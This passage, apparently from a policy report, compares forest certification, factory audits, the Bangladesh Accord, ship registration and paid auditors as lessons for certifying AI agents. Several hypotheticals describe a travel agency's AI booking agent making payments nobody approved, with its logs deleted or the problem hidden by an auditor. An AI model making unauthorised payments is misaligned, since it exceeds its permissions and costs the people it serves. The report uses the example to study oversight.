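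*The impacts of forest certification for Chilean forestry businesses* also found that the stricter scheme, the FSC, built on the industry's own. Both encouraged companies to obey the law, and the FSC pushed them to go further. Neither settled long-running disputes over workers' rights and indigenous peoples' land claims. Certifiers have no power to decide who owns a forest, though they can ask a company to consult its neighbours.

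Outside Chile, there is limited evidence that the FSC's stricter rules save more forest. A study in Sweden found that neither the FSC nor PEFC reduced forest degradation, and Dröge and colleagues found no difference between the two at national level. This may be because both schemes mostly certify forests at little risk of permanent clearing, where even a strict rule can prevent little clearing.

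Chile's experience suggests that the weakest safety standard for AI agents need not win when standards compete. The result would depend on whether large customers insisted on a particular certificate. If an airline accepted bookings from any agent with a safety certificate, developers would have good reason to choose the easiest certifier. If the airline accepted only certificates it trusted, a lenient certifier would have to tighten its standard or lose clients.

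## Voluntary codes and a binding safety agreement in the clothing industry

Clothing brands have tried both voluntary codes and a binding contract, sometimes in the same factories. From the 1990s, brands usually wrote their own codes of conduct and sent auditors to their suppliers. After a factory building collapsed in Bangladesh in 2013, about 200 brands eventually signed a contract with unions that made some of their safety promises enforceable. Factories under the contract repaired most of the hazards that inspectors found, while the codes had produced little lasting improvement. But a rival programme that brands ran themselves reported almost as many repairs, so the contract's legal force was probably not the only reason it worked.

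### Two decades of factory audits

Typical codes cover matters such as pay, hours and fire safety. The brand promises more orders to factories that comply and fewer to those that don't. Nike adopted this system early, after reports of abuses at its suppliers, and later gave its audit records to Richard Locke, a political scientist then at MIT.

*Does monitoring improve labor standards?* (Locke, Qin and Brause, 2007) analysed audits of more than 800 Nike suppliers in 51 countries between 1998 and 2005. Nike had invested heavily in monitoring, but by its own ratings nearly 80% of suppliers stayed at the same level or got worse. Conditions improved more where Nike also helped factories to schedule their work and raise their quality and efficiency. Bad planning forces factories to use overtime, and recording the overtime in an audit does not improve the planning.

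Later research on Nike partly supports this explanation. *Does Lean Improve Labor Standards?* (2017) followed more than 300 factories in 11 countries as some adopted lean manufacturing, a way of organising production to reduce waste and delay. Breaches of labour standards, mostly on wages and hours, fell by 15 percentage points in the factories that adopted it. Health and safety did not improve, perhaps because organising production better does not in itself remove hazards such as locked fire exits.

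Sarosh Kuruvilla, a labour scholar at Cornell University, obtained a much larger set of records from an auditing company. It covered about 40,000 audits in 13 industries over seven years. Kuruvilla, Ning Li and J. Lowell Jackson summarise the results in *Decent Work in a Globalized Economy*, a volume from the ILO (2021), the United Nations' labour agency:

| Average across the audits | About 2010 | About 2018 |
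|---|---|---|
| Working week | 60 hours | 55 hours |
| Days worked in a row without a rest day | 10.5 | 8.5 |
| Workers paid correctly | 90% | 94% |
| Labour violations per audit, all types | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Health and safety violations per audit | 2.5 | 5, after a peak above 6 |

The first three rows show progress, though better enforcement of national laws could explain it just as well as the codes could. The last two rows are also ambiguous. Factories may have become more dangerous, or auditors may have looked harder for hazards after the 2013 collapse. The mix of factories changed too, as brands took on new suppliers and dropped old ones.

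Kuruvilla therefore also looked at factories that auditors had visited repeatedly between 2014 and 2018. Hours, wages and the share of workers paid correctly showed no sustained improvement, even though auditors had visited some of these factories more than ten times. This is stronger evidence against the codes because it compares the same factories over time.

### Records that auditors could not trust

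Many of the records were false. The auditing company noted when its staff doubted the information a factory gave them, and by that measure about 45% of 40,458 audits were unreliable, according to The Conversation's *Why apparel brands' efforts to police their supply chains aren't working*. In China and India, which accounted for 31,652 of the audits, the share was more than half. In clothing factories alone it was 41%, according to Kuruvilla in the Toronto Star's *Inspections were designed to help, but garment workers’ plight ‘worse than ever’*. These figures count only cases where an auditor became suspicious.

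The false records also made factories look better than they were. Unreliable audits showed shorter working weeks and much higher compliance with wage laws than reliable ones. A brand that trusted every audit would have sent more orders to factories that were good at falsifying records. For this reason, Kuruvilla's book based its overall trends on the audits judged reliable. *Private regulation of labor standards in global supply chains*, by Jenkins and Kuruvilla, puts the number of those audits at more than 20,000.

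In Guangdong, China, consultants charge factories for help passing audits. They supply software that generates false payroll records, coach workers on what to say, and sometimes rent a better-looking factory for the day. One consultant posted work logs online for eight years, giving researchers an unusually detailed account of these practices.

Even honest auditors often disagree. When two brands audited the same factory in the same period, one rated it "acceptable" and the other found "major deficiencies". Kuruvilla's *Private Regulation of Labor Standards in Global Supply Chains* also describes a New Balance supplier whose scores ranged from 5 to 87 out of 100 over thirteen assessments in three years. The factory may have changed in that time, but a buyer can learn little about next month's conditions from a score that varies so much.

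A certifier of AI agents would face a similar problem if it relied on activity logs that the audited firm writes and stores. A travel agency could delete the entries for its AI agent's unauthorised purchases as easily as a factory can keep a second payroll. The certifier would need records from another source, such as the payment company or the airlines.

### When a failing grade costs a factory its orders

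Codes depend on brands rewarding good factories, and it is not clear that brands do so. The ILO chapter cites the first study to match one global company's purchasing records with its audit results, and that study found no relationship between the two. Factories with mediocre audit results received more orders, while improving ones received fewer. The staff who place orders are usually responsible for price and delivery, and those who check compliance often have little say in where the orders go.

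For some years, Gap, the American clothing retailer, treated poor audit results as problems to solve together with the factory. It later added the threat of lost business. *Cooperation and Punishment in Regulating Labor Standards* (Amengual and Distelhorst, 2020) used data from more than 1,000 Gap suppliers between 2010 and 2019 to compare factories that had narrowly failed an audit with those that had narrowly passed. Such factories are alike in most respects, so a later difference between them is probably due to the grade. A failing grade led factories to improve only after Gap began to threaten their orders.

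Another retailer combined a penalty with a reward. It gave suppliers five years to meet its standard and guaranteed to keep buying from them in the meantime, and compliance improved markedly. Voluntary programmes can therefore work when a brand is committed to them, but nobody outside the company can enforce that commitment.

### How the Bangladesh Accord worked

On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building near Dhaka collapsed, killing more than 1,100 people and injuring about 2,500. The local municipality had illegally allowed the owner to add floors to the eight-storey building. Kabeer, Haq and Sulaiman report that a crack appeared the day before the collapse and a municipal engineer recommended evacuation. A bank and several shops in the building closed, but the clothing factories on the upper floors told their workers to come in the next morning. Kabir, Maple and colleagues interviewed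 17 survivors for *The Current Health and Wellbeing of the Survivors of the Rana Plaza* (2019), most of whom said that managers had forced them to work that day. One recalled hearing that an engineer had checked the building and there was nothing to worry about.

Brands came under intense pressure as journalists and campaigners identified the labels made there. Within weeks, the first of them had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh. It worked as follows:

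1. Each brand signed a five-year contract with two global union federations, IndustriALL and UNI, and their Bangladeshi affiliates. It had to bring its suppliers into the programme and pay up to $500,000 a year towards the running costs, depending on how much it bought.
2. Independent engineers inspected the factories for structural, electrical and fire hazards. They answered to a committee on which brands and unions had equal numbers, with a neutral chair from the ILO.
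3. The Accord published the reports, normally within six weeks and with photographs of the hazards.
4. Each factory received a repair plan with a deadline for every item.
5. Brands had to make the repairs affordable, for example by paying higher prices, lending money or contributing directly. Workers kept their jobs and pay for up to six months if a factory closed for repairs.
6. Workers could refuse to enter a building that they had good reason to think unsafe, without losing pay.
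7. If a factory still refused to make repairs after warnings, every signatory had to stop buying from it.
8. If a brand broke its promises, the unions could take it to binding arbitration and ask a court in its home country to enforce the award.

Collective withdrawal of orders solved a problem that Locke had identified in ordinary codes. Suppose a factory sells to five brands and earns $300,000 a year from each, and a safe staircase costs $500,000. If one brand leaves over the staircase, the factory loses $300,000 a year and may soon find another customer. If all five have to leave, it loses $1.5 million a year, so building the staircase is cheaper.

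The right to refuse unsafe work most directly addressed what had happened at Rana Plaza, where managers overruled workers who had seen the danger. An equivalent rule for AI would let a travel agency's employee stop an AI agent that was making suspicious payments, without being punished if the payments turned out to be genuine.

### What the Accord repaired

Inspections began in February 2014. By October the engineers had visited 1,106 factories and listed more than 80,000 hazards, including overloaded floors, bad wiring and exits that workers could not use in a fire. They found 17 buildings so dangerous that production had to stop. Castleman (2016), in *The export of hazardous industries in 2015*, counted more than 150 signatories and reported that the Accord planned to inspect 1,800 factories. It eventually covered about 1,600 active factories and two million workers.

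Most factories missed their first deadlines, but by the time the Accord left Bangladesh in 2020, they had fixed more than 90% of the hazards found in the initial inspections. That percentage overstates how safe the buildings were, since it counts a missing exit sign and a missing fire alarm equally. Alarms and sprinkler systems were among the slowest repairs, and only a minority of factories had fixed everything on their original lists.

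The Accord covered every supplier of the brands that signed, so there is no exact comparison group. A rough one is the approximately 1,500 Bangladeshi factories that supplied neither the Accord's brands nor its rival's. The government inspected these factories with the ILO's help, and their repairs went much more slowly. But many were smaller firms with less money and no large foreign customer, so some of the gap would probably have existed without the Accord.

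### Taking two brands to arbitration

In 2016, IndustriALL and UNI brought cases against two brands at the Permanent Court of Arbitration in The Hague. The unions said the brands had not pressed their suppliers to meet repair deadlines or helped make the repairs affordable. In September 2017, the arbitrators decided the cases could proceed. One brand settled that December and the other in January 2018. The names of both brands remain confidential.

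The second brand agreed to pay $2.3 million, including $2 million for repairs at more than 150 factories. The repair money came to about $13,000 per factory, too little for major structural work. The cases still set a precedent for the other signatories, who had all signed the same contract. But reaching a settlement took more than a year, and a union with less money and legal help might not have tried.

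### The brands' own alternative

Walmart and Gap refused to sign the Accord, and in July 2013 they founded the Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety with other North American companies. It grew to 29 members, including Target. Like the Accord, it inspected factories, published repair plans and expelled factories that did not cooperate. Its members had obligations to each other, but unions were not parties to the agreement and could not take a brand to arbitration under it.

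| | Accord | Alliance |
|---|---|---|
| Who governed it | Brands and unions equally, with an ILO chair | A board with brand representatives and outside members, but no union partner |
| Sanction against a factory | Loss of orders from all signatories | Loss of orders from all members |
| Sanction against a brand | Unions could start binding arbitration | Unions had no right to start arbitration |
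| Repairs reported near the end | More than 90% | 93% |

The last row is evidence against the view that enforceable contracts are essential. One explanation is that the two programmes shared their most important sanction, since a factory in either one could lose several large customers at once. Gap's experience with penalties supports this explanation. But the Alliance measured its own progress. In 2016, labour groups checked factories that belonged to both programmes against the Accord's public reports and argued that the Alliance had described some as "on track" when important repairs were long overdue. The Alliance also worked alongside a stricter rival, which gave its members a reason not to fall far behind, so nobody knows how it would have performed alone.

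The two differed more clearly in whether brands could leave. The Alliance closed at the end of 2018, as planned. According to *Multinational enforcement of labor law*, 22 of the Alliance's 29 members later joined a successor body, Nirapon, and the other seven were free to leave. Accord signatories could not leave until their contract expired.

### An experiment with safety committees

The Alliance's factories provided the best evidence on whether brands can enforce a law that the state does not. After Rana Plaza, Bangladesh required factories to have safety committees of workers and managers, but many factories ignored the law. For *Multinational Enforcement of Labor Law* (2024), Boudreau worked with the Alliance's 29 buyers to test what would happen if they insisted that factories comply.

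The experiment covered 84 factories in 2017 and 2018. A random draw decided which half would face enforcement first, so the two groups should have differed only by chance. In the first group, committee members received a little training, and the Alliance monitored the factories intensively for six months, requiring reports and following up with emails, telephone calls and visits. The other factories served as the comparison until their turn came.

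In *Multinational enforcement of labour laws*, Boudreau finds that enforcement made factories more likely to comply with the law and produced a small but statistically significant improvement in safety indicators. Wages, employment and productivity did not detectably fall, which weakens the common objection that safety rules lead to job losses. The gains came mainly from factories that already had good managers. In badly managed factories, the committees did little for safety and workers became less satisfied with their jobs.

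The random draw makes this experiment more reliable than the comparisons of repair rates, but the experiment answers a narrower question. All 84 factories already belonged to the Alliance and stood to lose orders if they defied it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of closer enforcement by brands, not whether a contract with unions works better than a voluntary scheme. The buyers also had a statute to enforce. If a government repealed such a law, or never passed one, private bodies would have to agree on a rule before they could enforce it.

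### What happened to pay

Safer buildings may have left workers worse off in other ways. In *The Effect of International Scrutiny on Manufacturing Workers*, Bossavie, Cho and Heath (2020) compared garment workers with workers in other industries after Rana Plaza. They found that working conditions improved, but women's wages rose at first and then fell in the longer run, and workers became less likely to have a formal contract.

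Their data came from six national labour force surveys between 2003 and 2016. As they explain for VoxEU, they combined other industries into a "synthetic" comparison group that resembled the garment industry on wages, conditions and other outcomes before the disaster. They did this separately for men and women.

This method measures the combined effect of everything that changed for the industry after the collapse. The government raised the monthly minimum wage from 3,000 to 5,300 taka (about $68), brands joined the Accord or the Alliance, and some buyers avoided small subcontractors. The initial rise in women's pay is consistent with the new minimum wage, which inflation then eroded. The later fall might also mean that factories recovered the cost of repairs from their workers, but the study cannot isolate the Accord's effect. Boudreau found no such loss of pay, but her experiment lasted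 less than a year and required committees, which cost much less than new staircases.

### What the Accord did not cover

The Accord covered only its signatories' suppliers in Bangladesh. The Taipei Times (2013) pointed out that factories in China, Honduras, Indonesia, Pakistan and Vietnam would still get "check the box" audits. Buyers could in principle avoid the cost of repairs by moving their orders to those countries, although the Accord required its larger buyers to keep ordering from Bangladesh for the first two years.

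The Accord mainly covered building safety. It did not set wages or working hours, and its first version did not include boilers. The Accord added boilers to its programme after a boiler explosion in July 2017 killed at least ten people at Multifabs, a factory near Dhaka that supplied Accord brands. *Ten Years After Rana Plaza* (Sultan, Antara and Islam, 2023) still lists decent wages, social protection and workers' voice among the remaining tasks.

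### A state that wanted the inspectors to leave

Bangladesh's government and factory owners came to resent the Accord, a foreign-run body that could cut a factory off from its customers. When brands and unions agreed on a second contract, a factory owner who had lost business under the Accord challenged it in court. In 2018, the High Court ordered the Accord to stop operating in Bangladesh by the end of November. Appeals delayed the order until May 2019, when the Accord and the main association of factory owners agreed on a handover.

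On 1 June 2020, the new RMG (ready-made garments) Sustainability Council took over the Accord's inspections, staff and complaints system. Brands, unions and factory owners each hold a third of the seats on its board. Under the Accord, unions had held half the votes and factory owners none. The council has kept much of the Accord's method, but the firms under inspection now help oversee the inspectors. This creates a risk of capture, even though the owners cannot outvote the brands and unions together.

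The handover qualifies the argument that a private contract can survive a hostile government, because Bangladesh could stop inspectors from working on its territory. A government would have less power to block inspections under an AI standard, because auditors can test some agents over the internet from another country. It would have just as much power if a test required access to a developer's offices or computers.

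The International Accord for Health and Safety in the Textile and Garment Industry, a new contract that took effect on 1 September 2021, kept the brands' legal duties and the unions' right to take brands to arbitration. The council carried out the inspections in Bangladesh. A further version began on 1 November 2023 for three years and renews automatically for another three, so the Bangladeshi programme continues past November 2026.

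The new contract also allowed the programme to expand to other countries. The first was Pakistan, where an agreement began in 2023 with an initial term of three years. In 2012, a fire had killed more than 250 people at a Pakistani clothing factory that had received a safety certificate only weeks earlier. Pakistani suppliers of the signatory brands now face the same independent inspections, public reports and risk of losing orders. But signing the Bangladesh agreement does not oblige a brand to sign the Pakistani one, so unions had to recruit the brands again.

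## How unions, insurers and classification societies police ships under lax flags

Shipping is the closest of the three comparisons to an AI company that moves to a lenient state, because a shipowner can change the law that governs a ship by registering it in another country, often without the ship ever going there. A clothing factory has to obey the labour law of the country it stands in. Unions, insurers and the private bodies that inspect ships have imposed standards on many ships registered under lenient flags. But these groups depend heavily on governments that control ports, and hundreds of old tankers have now left the system.

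### Why owners register ships abroad

A ship is subject to the law of the country whose flag it flies. A ship flies a flag of convenience when its owner registers it in a country with which the owner has little connection, usually to get lighter rules and lower costs. For example, a Greek company can register a tanker in Liberia, hire the crew in the Philippines and never send the ship to Liberia. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea requires a "genuine link" between owner and flag state. The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) is an association of transport unions. Its paper *Flags of Convenience* reports that countries with open registries, which accept foreign owners, widely ignore this rule.

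In the 1920s an American shipping line adopted the Panamanian flag to get around Prohibition. After the Second World War, owners in rich countries registered many more ships under foreign flags to escape taxes and strong unions. *Trade Union Regime Formation Under the Conditions of Globalization* (Koch-Baumgarten, 1998) compares this reflagging to moving a factory abroad. Open registries let owners hire crews from anywhere, so they replaced northern Europeans with cheaper workers from southern Europe, Korea and Africa, and later from the Philippines. The flag states collected fees at little expense.

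Ship registration fits the theory of a race to the bottom unusually well, because changing a ship's flag costs far less than moving a factory.

Open registries now dominate world shipping. *Maritime and other transport* (2026), from the UN's trade and development agency, UNCTAD, puts the world fleet's carrying capacity at 2.5 billion deadweight tons at the start of 2026. Liberia's registry had 447 million tons, Panama's 350 million and the Marshall Islands' 318 million, together about 45% of the total. *Over 55% of the global merchant fleet sails under an open flag*, from the shipping research institute ISL, puts the share of the ten largest open registries at 55%. Greek companies own more tonnage than those of any other country, but only 789 ships fly the Greek flag.

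Open registries are not always lax. The International Chamber of Shipping, which represents shipowners, rates flag states on 19 criteria. In MarineLink's *ICS Publishes 2025-2026 Flag State Performance Table* (2026), the five largest open registries each had at most one poor mark. Shipowners have an interest in defending the flags they use, but the ratings draw partly on governments' port inspections. Smaller registries, such as those of Togo, Cameroon and the Comoros, have the worst records.

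### How dockworkers help seafarers

Seafarers have little power over their employers. A crew may come from several countries and belong to different unions, and the owner can replace it quickly. Dockworkers are in a stronger position because a port can't move abroad, and they can delay a ship by refusing to load or unload it. The ITF's campaign, which began in 1948, uses their position to win contracts for seafarers:

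1. When a ship docks, an ITF inspector, usually employed by a local union, may go on board.
2. If the ship has an ITF agreement, the inspector checks the payroll and talks to the crew.
3. If it has none, the inspector presses the owner to sign one and may threaten a boycott by dockworkers. The ITF's London office supplies information about the ship's movements and past disputes.
4. Once the owner signs, inspectors in other ports can check that the crew receives the agreed pay.

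Suppose an agreement would add $60,000 a year to a ship's wage bill and an idle day in port costs the owner $20,000. The owner saves money by signing if it expects that boycotts would otherwise delay the ship more than three days a year. An owner whose ships never visit ports with strong unions has no such reason to sign.

The method took decades to develop. The boycotts of the 1950s and 1960s had no lasting effect, and in 1971 the unions agreed to appoint inspectors. Even then, some owners tried to take back the wages they had paid under pressure, and many seafarers who had recovered unpaid wages were blacklisted. The campaign declined in the 1980s and recovered in the 1990s, when the ITF added inspectors in more countries and gave them shared records on ships and owners.

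As boycotts became harder to avoid, some owners began negotiating together. In 2001 an employers' group and the ITF reached the first industry-wide pay agreement for seafarers on flag-of-convenience ships. These talks became the International Bargaining Forum, which sets pay and conditions for the ships of participating companies. According to the ITF, its agreements also cover rest periods, the maximum time on board and the journey home. An inspector can demand a ship's logs and speak to the crew in private. If a seafarer complains, the inspector can call the visit routine to protect the seafarer's identity.

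Dockworkers had their own reasons to help. In the 1990s some owners began using ships' crews to handle cargo, so the ITF added a clause that protects seafarers who refuse to do dockworkers' jobs. Seafarers' unions in rich countries wanted higher pay on foreign-flagged ships so that their own members could compete for jobs, while some in poorer countries were willing to accept less to win work. Koch-Baumgarten concludes that the arrangement depends on conditions specific to transport and would not transfer to other industries. An AI agent, for example, can't be held in port, so a similar campaign would need some other point of access that the agent's owner can't avoid.

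National strike law largely determines where the method works. In Finland, the law protects dockworkers who boycott a ship to help its crew, and a union official there said such boycotts always succeed. In the United States, an inspector cannot always legally call a boycott and may have to look for breaches of the crew's existing contracts instead. In Britain, once one of the campaign's strongholds, changes to the law under Margaret Thatcher made such boycotts unworkable. A government can therefore weaken this form of private enforcement by changing its strike law alone.

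### How many ships the agreements cover

| Period | Ships with ITF agreements | Share of flag-of-convenience ships |
|---|---|---|
| 1990 | not given | Less than 8% |
| 2000 | not given | More than 30% |
| Mid-2000s | About 6,000 | About 30% |
| Now | About 15,000 | About half |

According to its own figures, the International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) currently has agreements covering about 15% of the world's merchant fleet, and more than 130 inspectors and contacts in over 100 ports across 55 countries.

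Outside figures partly support the ITF's claims. Koch-Baumgarten's estimate of 29% in 1998 fits the trend, although her research drew heavily on the ITF's archives. UNCTAD counts about 116,000 ships of at least 100 gross tons, and the 15,000 ships with agreements would be 13% of these. They would be 24% of the 62,000 ships above 1,000 gross tons, if all of them were that large. The ITF's 15% is therefore plausible, but UNCTAD's data can't confirm the number of agreements. The ITF's claim to cover half of flag-of-convenience ships also depends on which flags it lists as flags of convenience.

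At the 2025 rate, ITF inspectors visit each ship covered by an agreement about once every three years on average. The ITF reports that its inspectors made over 9,000 visits to flag-of-convenience ships that year, including 4,074 to ships without an agreement. That leaves about 4,900 visits for some 15,000 covered ships.

The inspectors recovered more than $45.2 million in unpaid wages that year, including $31.8 million on ships without agreements. That is about $7,800 per visit to a ship without an agreement and $2,700 per visit to a ship with one. The agreements may have made owners pay more reliably. But owners who already paid properly had less to lose by signing, so the gap could also reflect a selection effect. Inspectors may also have chosen ships without agreements because their crews had complained.

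Owners can also look for a less demanding labour agreement. The ITF says a Slovenian body called the International Seafarers' Union is a sham that operates alongside a company selling anti-union services to shipowners. It also says one owner that bought the body's agreements left seafarers unpaid for months on a ship off Nigeria. Like the FSC in forestry, the ITF has to persuade others that its standard is worth more than a cheaper rival's.

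### What inspectors and insurers can refuse

A classification society is a private body that sets technical rules for ships. Its surveyors check the hull and machinery during construction and at regular intervals afterwards. A ship that meets the rules is "in class", but the society can suspend or withdraw its class if the owner neglects a repair the surveyor has required. The class certificate covers the ship's condition and does not show whether the owner pays the crew. The owner chooses and pays the society, which gives the society a reason to be lenient.

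Classification societies also work for governments. According to *Abandoned at Sea and Stranded in Port*, by Simic, Hess and colleagues, flag states commonly delegate the safety checks required by international treaties to these societies. A surveyor may therefore enforce public rules for a government that has few inspectors of its own.

Protection and indemnity (P&I) clubs insure shipowners against claims for harm to others, such as oil spills and injuries to crew. They are mutual insurers, so the shipowners in a club share its losses and have a reason to keep dangerous ships out. A club can refuse to insure a ship or require repairs first. It will normally also insist that the ship stay in class, so an owner whose ship loses its class may soon lose its insurance too. The clubs in the main association, the International Group, insure most of the world's ocean-going fleet, according to S&P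 Global.

An insurer's refusal to cover a ship hurts the owner partly because governments require insurance. Under international treaties, ships above a certain size need cover for oil pollution, and a port can turn away a ship that lacks it. Clubs issue a document called a blue card as proof of this cover. West P&I's public register, *Vessel search*, lists each ship's blue cards and is updated daily.

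Many ships' insurers are hard for people outside the industry to identify. The Kyiv School of Economics (KSE, 2025) searched 42 public databases and found P&I cover for 8,935 tankers, 63.5% of the world total. The others may have been insured, but a port or coastal town could not have confirmed it from those databases.

Insurance also has to pay for stranded crews. The Maritime Labour Convention, an international treaty, requires owners to have financial security in case they abandon their seafarers, and P&I clubs usually provide it. The insurer should help promptly when a seafarer asks. A seafarer on the ship off Nigeria told the ITF that the ship's insurer offered help in December 2025, after he had gone unpaid for months, but then said it was waiting for the owner's permission. Simic and colleagues also blame inactive P&I clubs for some of the treaty's poor results.

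### How port governments enforce the rules

A government has the most power over a foreign ship when the ship is in one of its ports. Under port state control, its inspectors can board the ship and detain it until the owner corrects serious faults. They apply international rules, regardless of the flag state's own law. A lenient flag is therefore much less useful to an owner whose ships call at strict ports.

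Like registries, ports could compete for ships by relaxing their standards, in this case by making inspections easier. To reduce this risk, governments coordinate inspections through nine regional agreements. Members of the Paris agreement, which covers Europe and the North Atlantic, carry out more than 17,000 inspections a year. They also place flags on white, grey and black lists according to how well their ships comply. This gives a registry a commercial reason to refuse bad ships, because a poor rating brings more inspections for all its customers. In 2021, Liberia and Panama were on the white list, while St Kitts and Nevis was on the grey one.

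These lists are evidence that port inspections can distinguish between flags, but they do not measure how much safer inspections make ships. Inspectors concentrate on ships they expect to be bad, so simply comparing inspected and uninspected ships would be misleading. A ship that repeatedly fails in Europe can also move to a region with weaker checks, so better inspection results in European ports might reflect bad ships leaving as well as ships improving.

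Public inspectors have been much less useful for finding abandoned crews. Simic and colleagues analysed 854 cases recorded between 2019 and 2024 in a joint database of the ILO and the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the UN's shipping agency. The ITF had reported 802 of them, flag states 29 and port states none. Port governments may have detained some of these ships or helped their crews without filing a report, but the database supports the ITF's claim to be the main body that uncovers such cases.

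Finding a problem on a ship is not enough to stop it from sailing. ITF's *Abandoned and unpaid* describes a Turkish-owned ship in Las Palmas, in the Canary Islands, that had fake safety papers and a forged certificate of insurance for wages. Its crew was owed $68,000. An insurer cannot refuse a ship that forges a certificate instead of applying for cover. A union inspector can compare a ship's papers with the facts, but detaining the ship usually takes a port authority or a court.

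### The crews that owners abandon

An owner abandons a seafarer by refusing to pay for the journey home, failing to provide necessities such as food, or cutting ties, for example by leaving wages unpaid for at least two months. The ITF counted 6,223 abandoned seafarers on 410 ships in 2025, up from 4,726 on 312 ships in 2024. Owners owed them $25.8 million, of which the ITF recovered $16.5 million. At the start of 2026, 176 of the cases were still unresolved.

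Simic and colleagues attribute some of the 2023 rise in recorded abandonments to the end of pandemic restrictions, which had kept ITF inspectors off ships. Part of the longer-term increase comes from the union getting better at finding cases, so abandonment itself has grown more slowly than the recorded numbers.

Of the 410 abandoned ships, 337 (82%) flew flags of convenience. The ITF estimates that about 30% of the world's roughly 100,000 merchant ships fly such flags. On those figures, ships under flags of convenience were about ten times as likely to be abandoned as other ships. But the comparison is not entirely fair, because national fleets include many vessels that stay near home, where a crew is less likely to be stranded.

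The differences between open registries matter just as much. Panama had the most cases in 2025, with 68, but it has one of the world's largest registries. Liberia had 17 cases among roughly 5,400 ships. Tanzania and the Comoros had 41 and 34 in much smaller fleets. According to Simic and colleagues, such registries accept old ships of doubtful ownership to raise revenue, and some cancel a ship's registration when its owner abandons the crew, leaving the crew with no flag state to turn to.

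Mainstream insurance does not prevent abandonment either. The ITF could not identify an insurer for 192 of the 410 ships, but three P&I clubs in the International Group insured at least 39 of them. A club can pay to send a crew home, but the owner may still run out of money or walk away.

### Tankers that left the mainstream

The shadow fleet consists mainly of old tankers that carry oil for countries under sanctions, especially Russia. The Centre for Research on Energy and Clean Air (CREA), which tracks Russian energy exports, defines a Russian shadow vessel in *Flags of inconvenience* as one with no owner or insurer in the countries imposing sanctions. Those countries enforce their price cap on Russian oil through their own shipping and insurance companies, so a shadow vessel can ignore it.

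Governments, not private bodies, started this exclusion. Lin explains in *Governments should address shadow fleet's safety issues in sanction rules* that tankers lose access to insurance and maintenance in much of the world after governments blacklist them. But losing these services did not stop the ships from sailing. In April 2024, S&P Global counted 591 tankers that had broken sanctions or were at high risk of doing so, and 60% of them lacked P&I cover. By May 2025 it counted 940, of which 82% lacked cover, so the number without cover had risen from about 350 to about 770.

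Refusing services to dangerous ships can make them more dangerous if they keep trading, because they lose good maintenance as well as insurance. Crews suffer too. Most crew abandonments on larger tankers in 2025 were on shadow-fleet ships, according to Infomarine's *Two thirds of tanker abandonments involve shadow fleet vessels*.

The owners are also hard to punish. (Re)in Asia's *IUMI 2025* (2025) reports that 81% of the fleet's new owners since 2022 were newly formed companies, and that 94% of these owned only one ship. Unlike a company with twenty ships, a single-ship company has no other business that a violation could put at risk, and the people behind it can start another company under a new name.

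New registries took in some of these ships. The Maritime Executive cites CREA's finding that six registries had flagged no Russian oil tankers before the 2022 invasion of Ukraine but had 162 shadow vessels between them by September 2025. As governments pressed registries to remove such ships, more owners began using false flags, claiming a registration that does not exist. CREA counted 113 shadow vessels using false flags in the first nine months of 2025. A false flag voids a ship's insurance, so the public might have to pay to clean up an oil spill.

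The problem extends beyond Russian oil. *IMO Identifies Nearly 600 Ships Flying False Flags as Maritime Fraud Expands* (Schuler, 2026) reports that the IMO has identified 587 ships of all kinds under false flags, up from 529 in April. Fraudsters build websites that imitate real registries, and some ships claim to belong to countries that have no international registry. In April 2026 the IMO approved voluntary guidelines on checking ships and owners before registration. Professional Mariner's *New IMO guidelines target ships flying false flags* notes that no binding international rules govern registration.

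Governments, unlike private bodies, can act against false flags by sending warships to board vessels on the high seas that they reasonably suspect of having no nationality. Western navies stopped nine such tankers in about eight weeks around the start of 2026, according to Schuler's *Western Seizures Drive Sanctioned Tankers Back to Russian Registry* (2026). By September, CREA had credited Europe's detentions with reducing the number of false-flagged tankers in the shadow fleet, according to The Maritime Executive's *CREA*. The IMO's total could still rise because it includes other ships. Boarding does not always stop a voyage. In November, EU forces confirmed that the tanker *Midag* had a false flag and then let it continue, according to The Insider's *EU forces board Russian “shadow fleet” tanker* (2026).

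Some owners responded by moving their ships to a genuine flag willing to protect them. The Insider's *More than 100 "shadow fleet" oil tankers have switched* (2026) reports that 107 tankers joined the Russian registry between January 2025 and June 2026. Most were already under sanctions. ICDS, an Estonian defence research centre, explains in *Under the Russian Flag* (2026) that European states lose their best legal ground for boarding a tanker once it has a valid Russian registration. Such a ship can do without Western insurers and strict ports as long as Russia will register it and other countries will let it unload.

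## What happens when the audited firm pays the auditor

Shipowners pay the societies that class their ships, many factories pay their own auditors, and AI companies pay the firms that certify their agents. An auditor that depends on a client for income has a reason to report what the client wants to hear. In an experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, changing who chose and paid the auditors cut false reports by about 80%, and the dirtiest factories then polluted less. In most AI auditing, the audited company still chooses and pays the auditor, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat.

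### Why a strict auditor loses business

Suppose a travel agency pays an auditor $10,000 a year to check its AI booking agent, and would normally keep the auditor for another five years. The auditor finds that the agent sometimes makes payments nobody approved. Reporting this may annoy the agency enough to hire someone else, while hiding it hurts the auditor only if the truth comes out. Leniency pays if

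chance of losing the client × future fees > chance of exposure × cost of exposure

If a strict report has a 50% chance of losing a client worth $50,000, it costs the auditor $25,000 on average. If hiding the problem has a 2% chance of exposure, and exposure would cost $500,000 in lawsuits and lost customers, hiding it costs $10,000 on average.

If clients leave strict auditors for lenient ones, the lenient firms grow, even if no auditor makes this calculation and every auditor sincerely believes its own reports. Standards can compete in the same way, as PEFC did with the FSC in forestry.

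Jodi Short, Michael Toffel and Andrea Hugill analysed nearly 17,000 supplier audits for *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (2016). Auditors reported fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also reported fewer if a team member had audited the factory before, if the team had less experience or training, or if all its members were men. The payment finding is not conclusive, because buyers may choose to pay for audits of the factories they trust least, and those factories may really have more violations. A randomised experiment can rule out that explanation.

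### The experiment in Gujarat

Since 1996, Gujarat has required factories with high pollution potential to submit a yearly audit to the state's pollution regulator. Auditors visit three times a year to measure pollution in each factory's wastewater and chimney smoke. Under the original system, the factory hired and paid the auditor. As safeguards, an audit firm could work for the same factory for at most three years in a row, its teams needed recertification every two years, and it could lose its certification for false reports.

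Nobody involved trusted the results. Factories paid about 24,000 rupees on average for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common type of plant, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently skipping some measurements.

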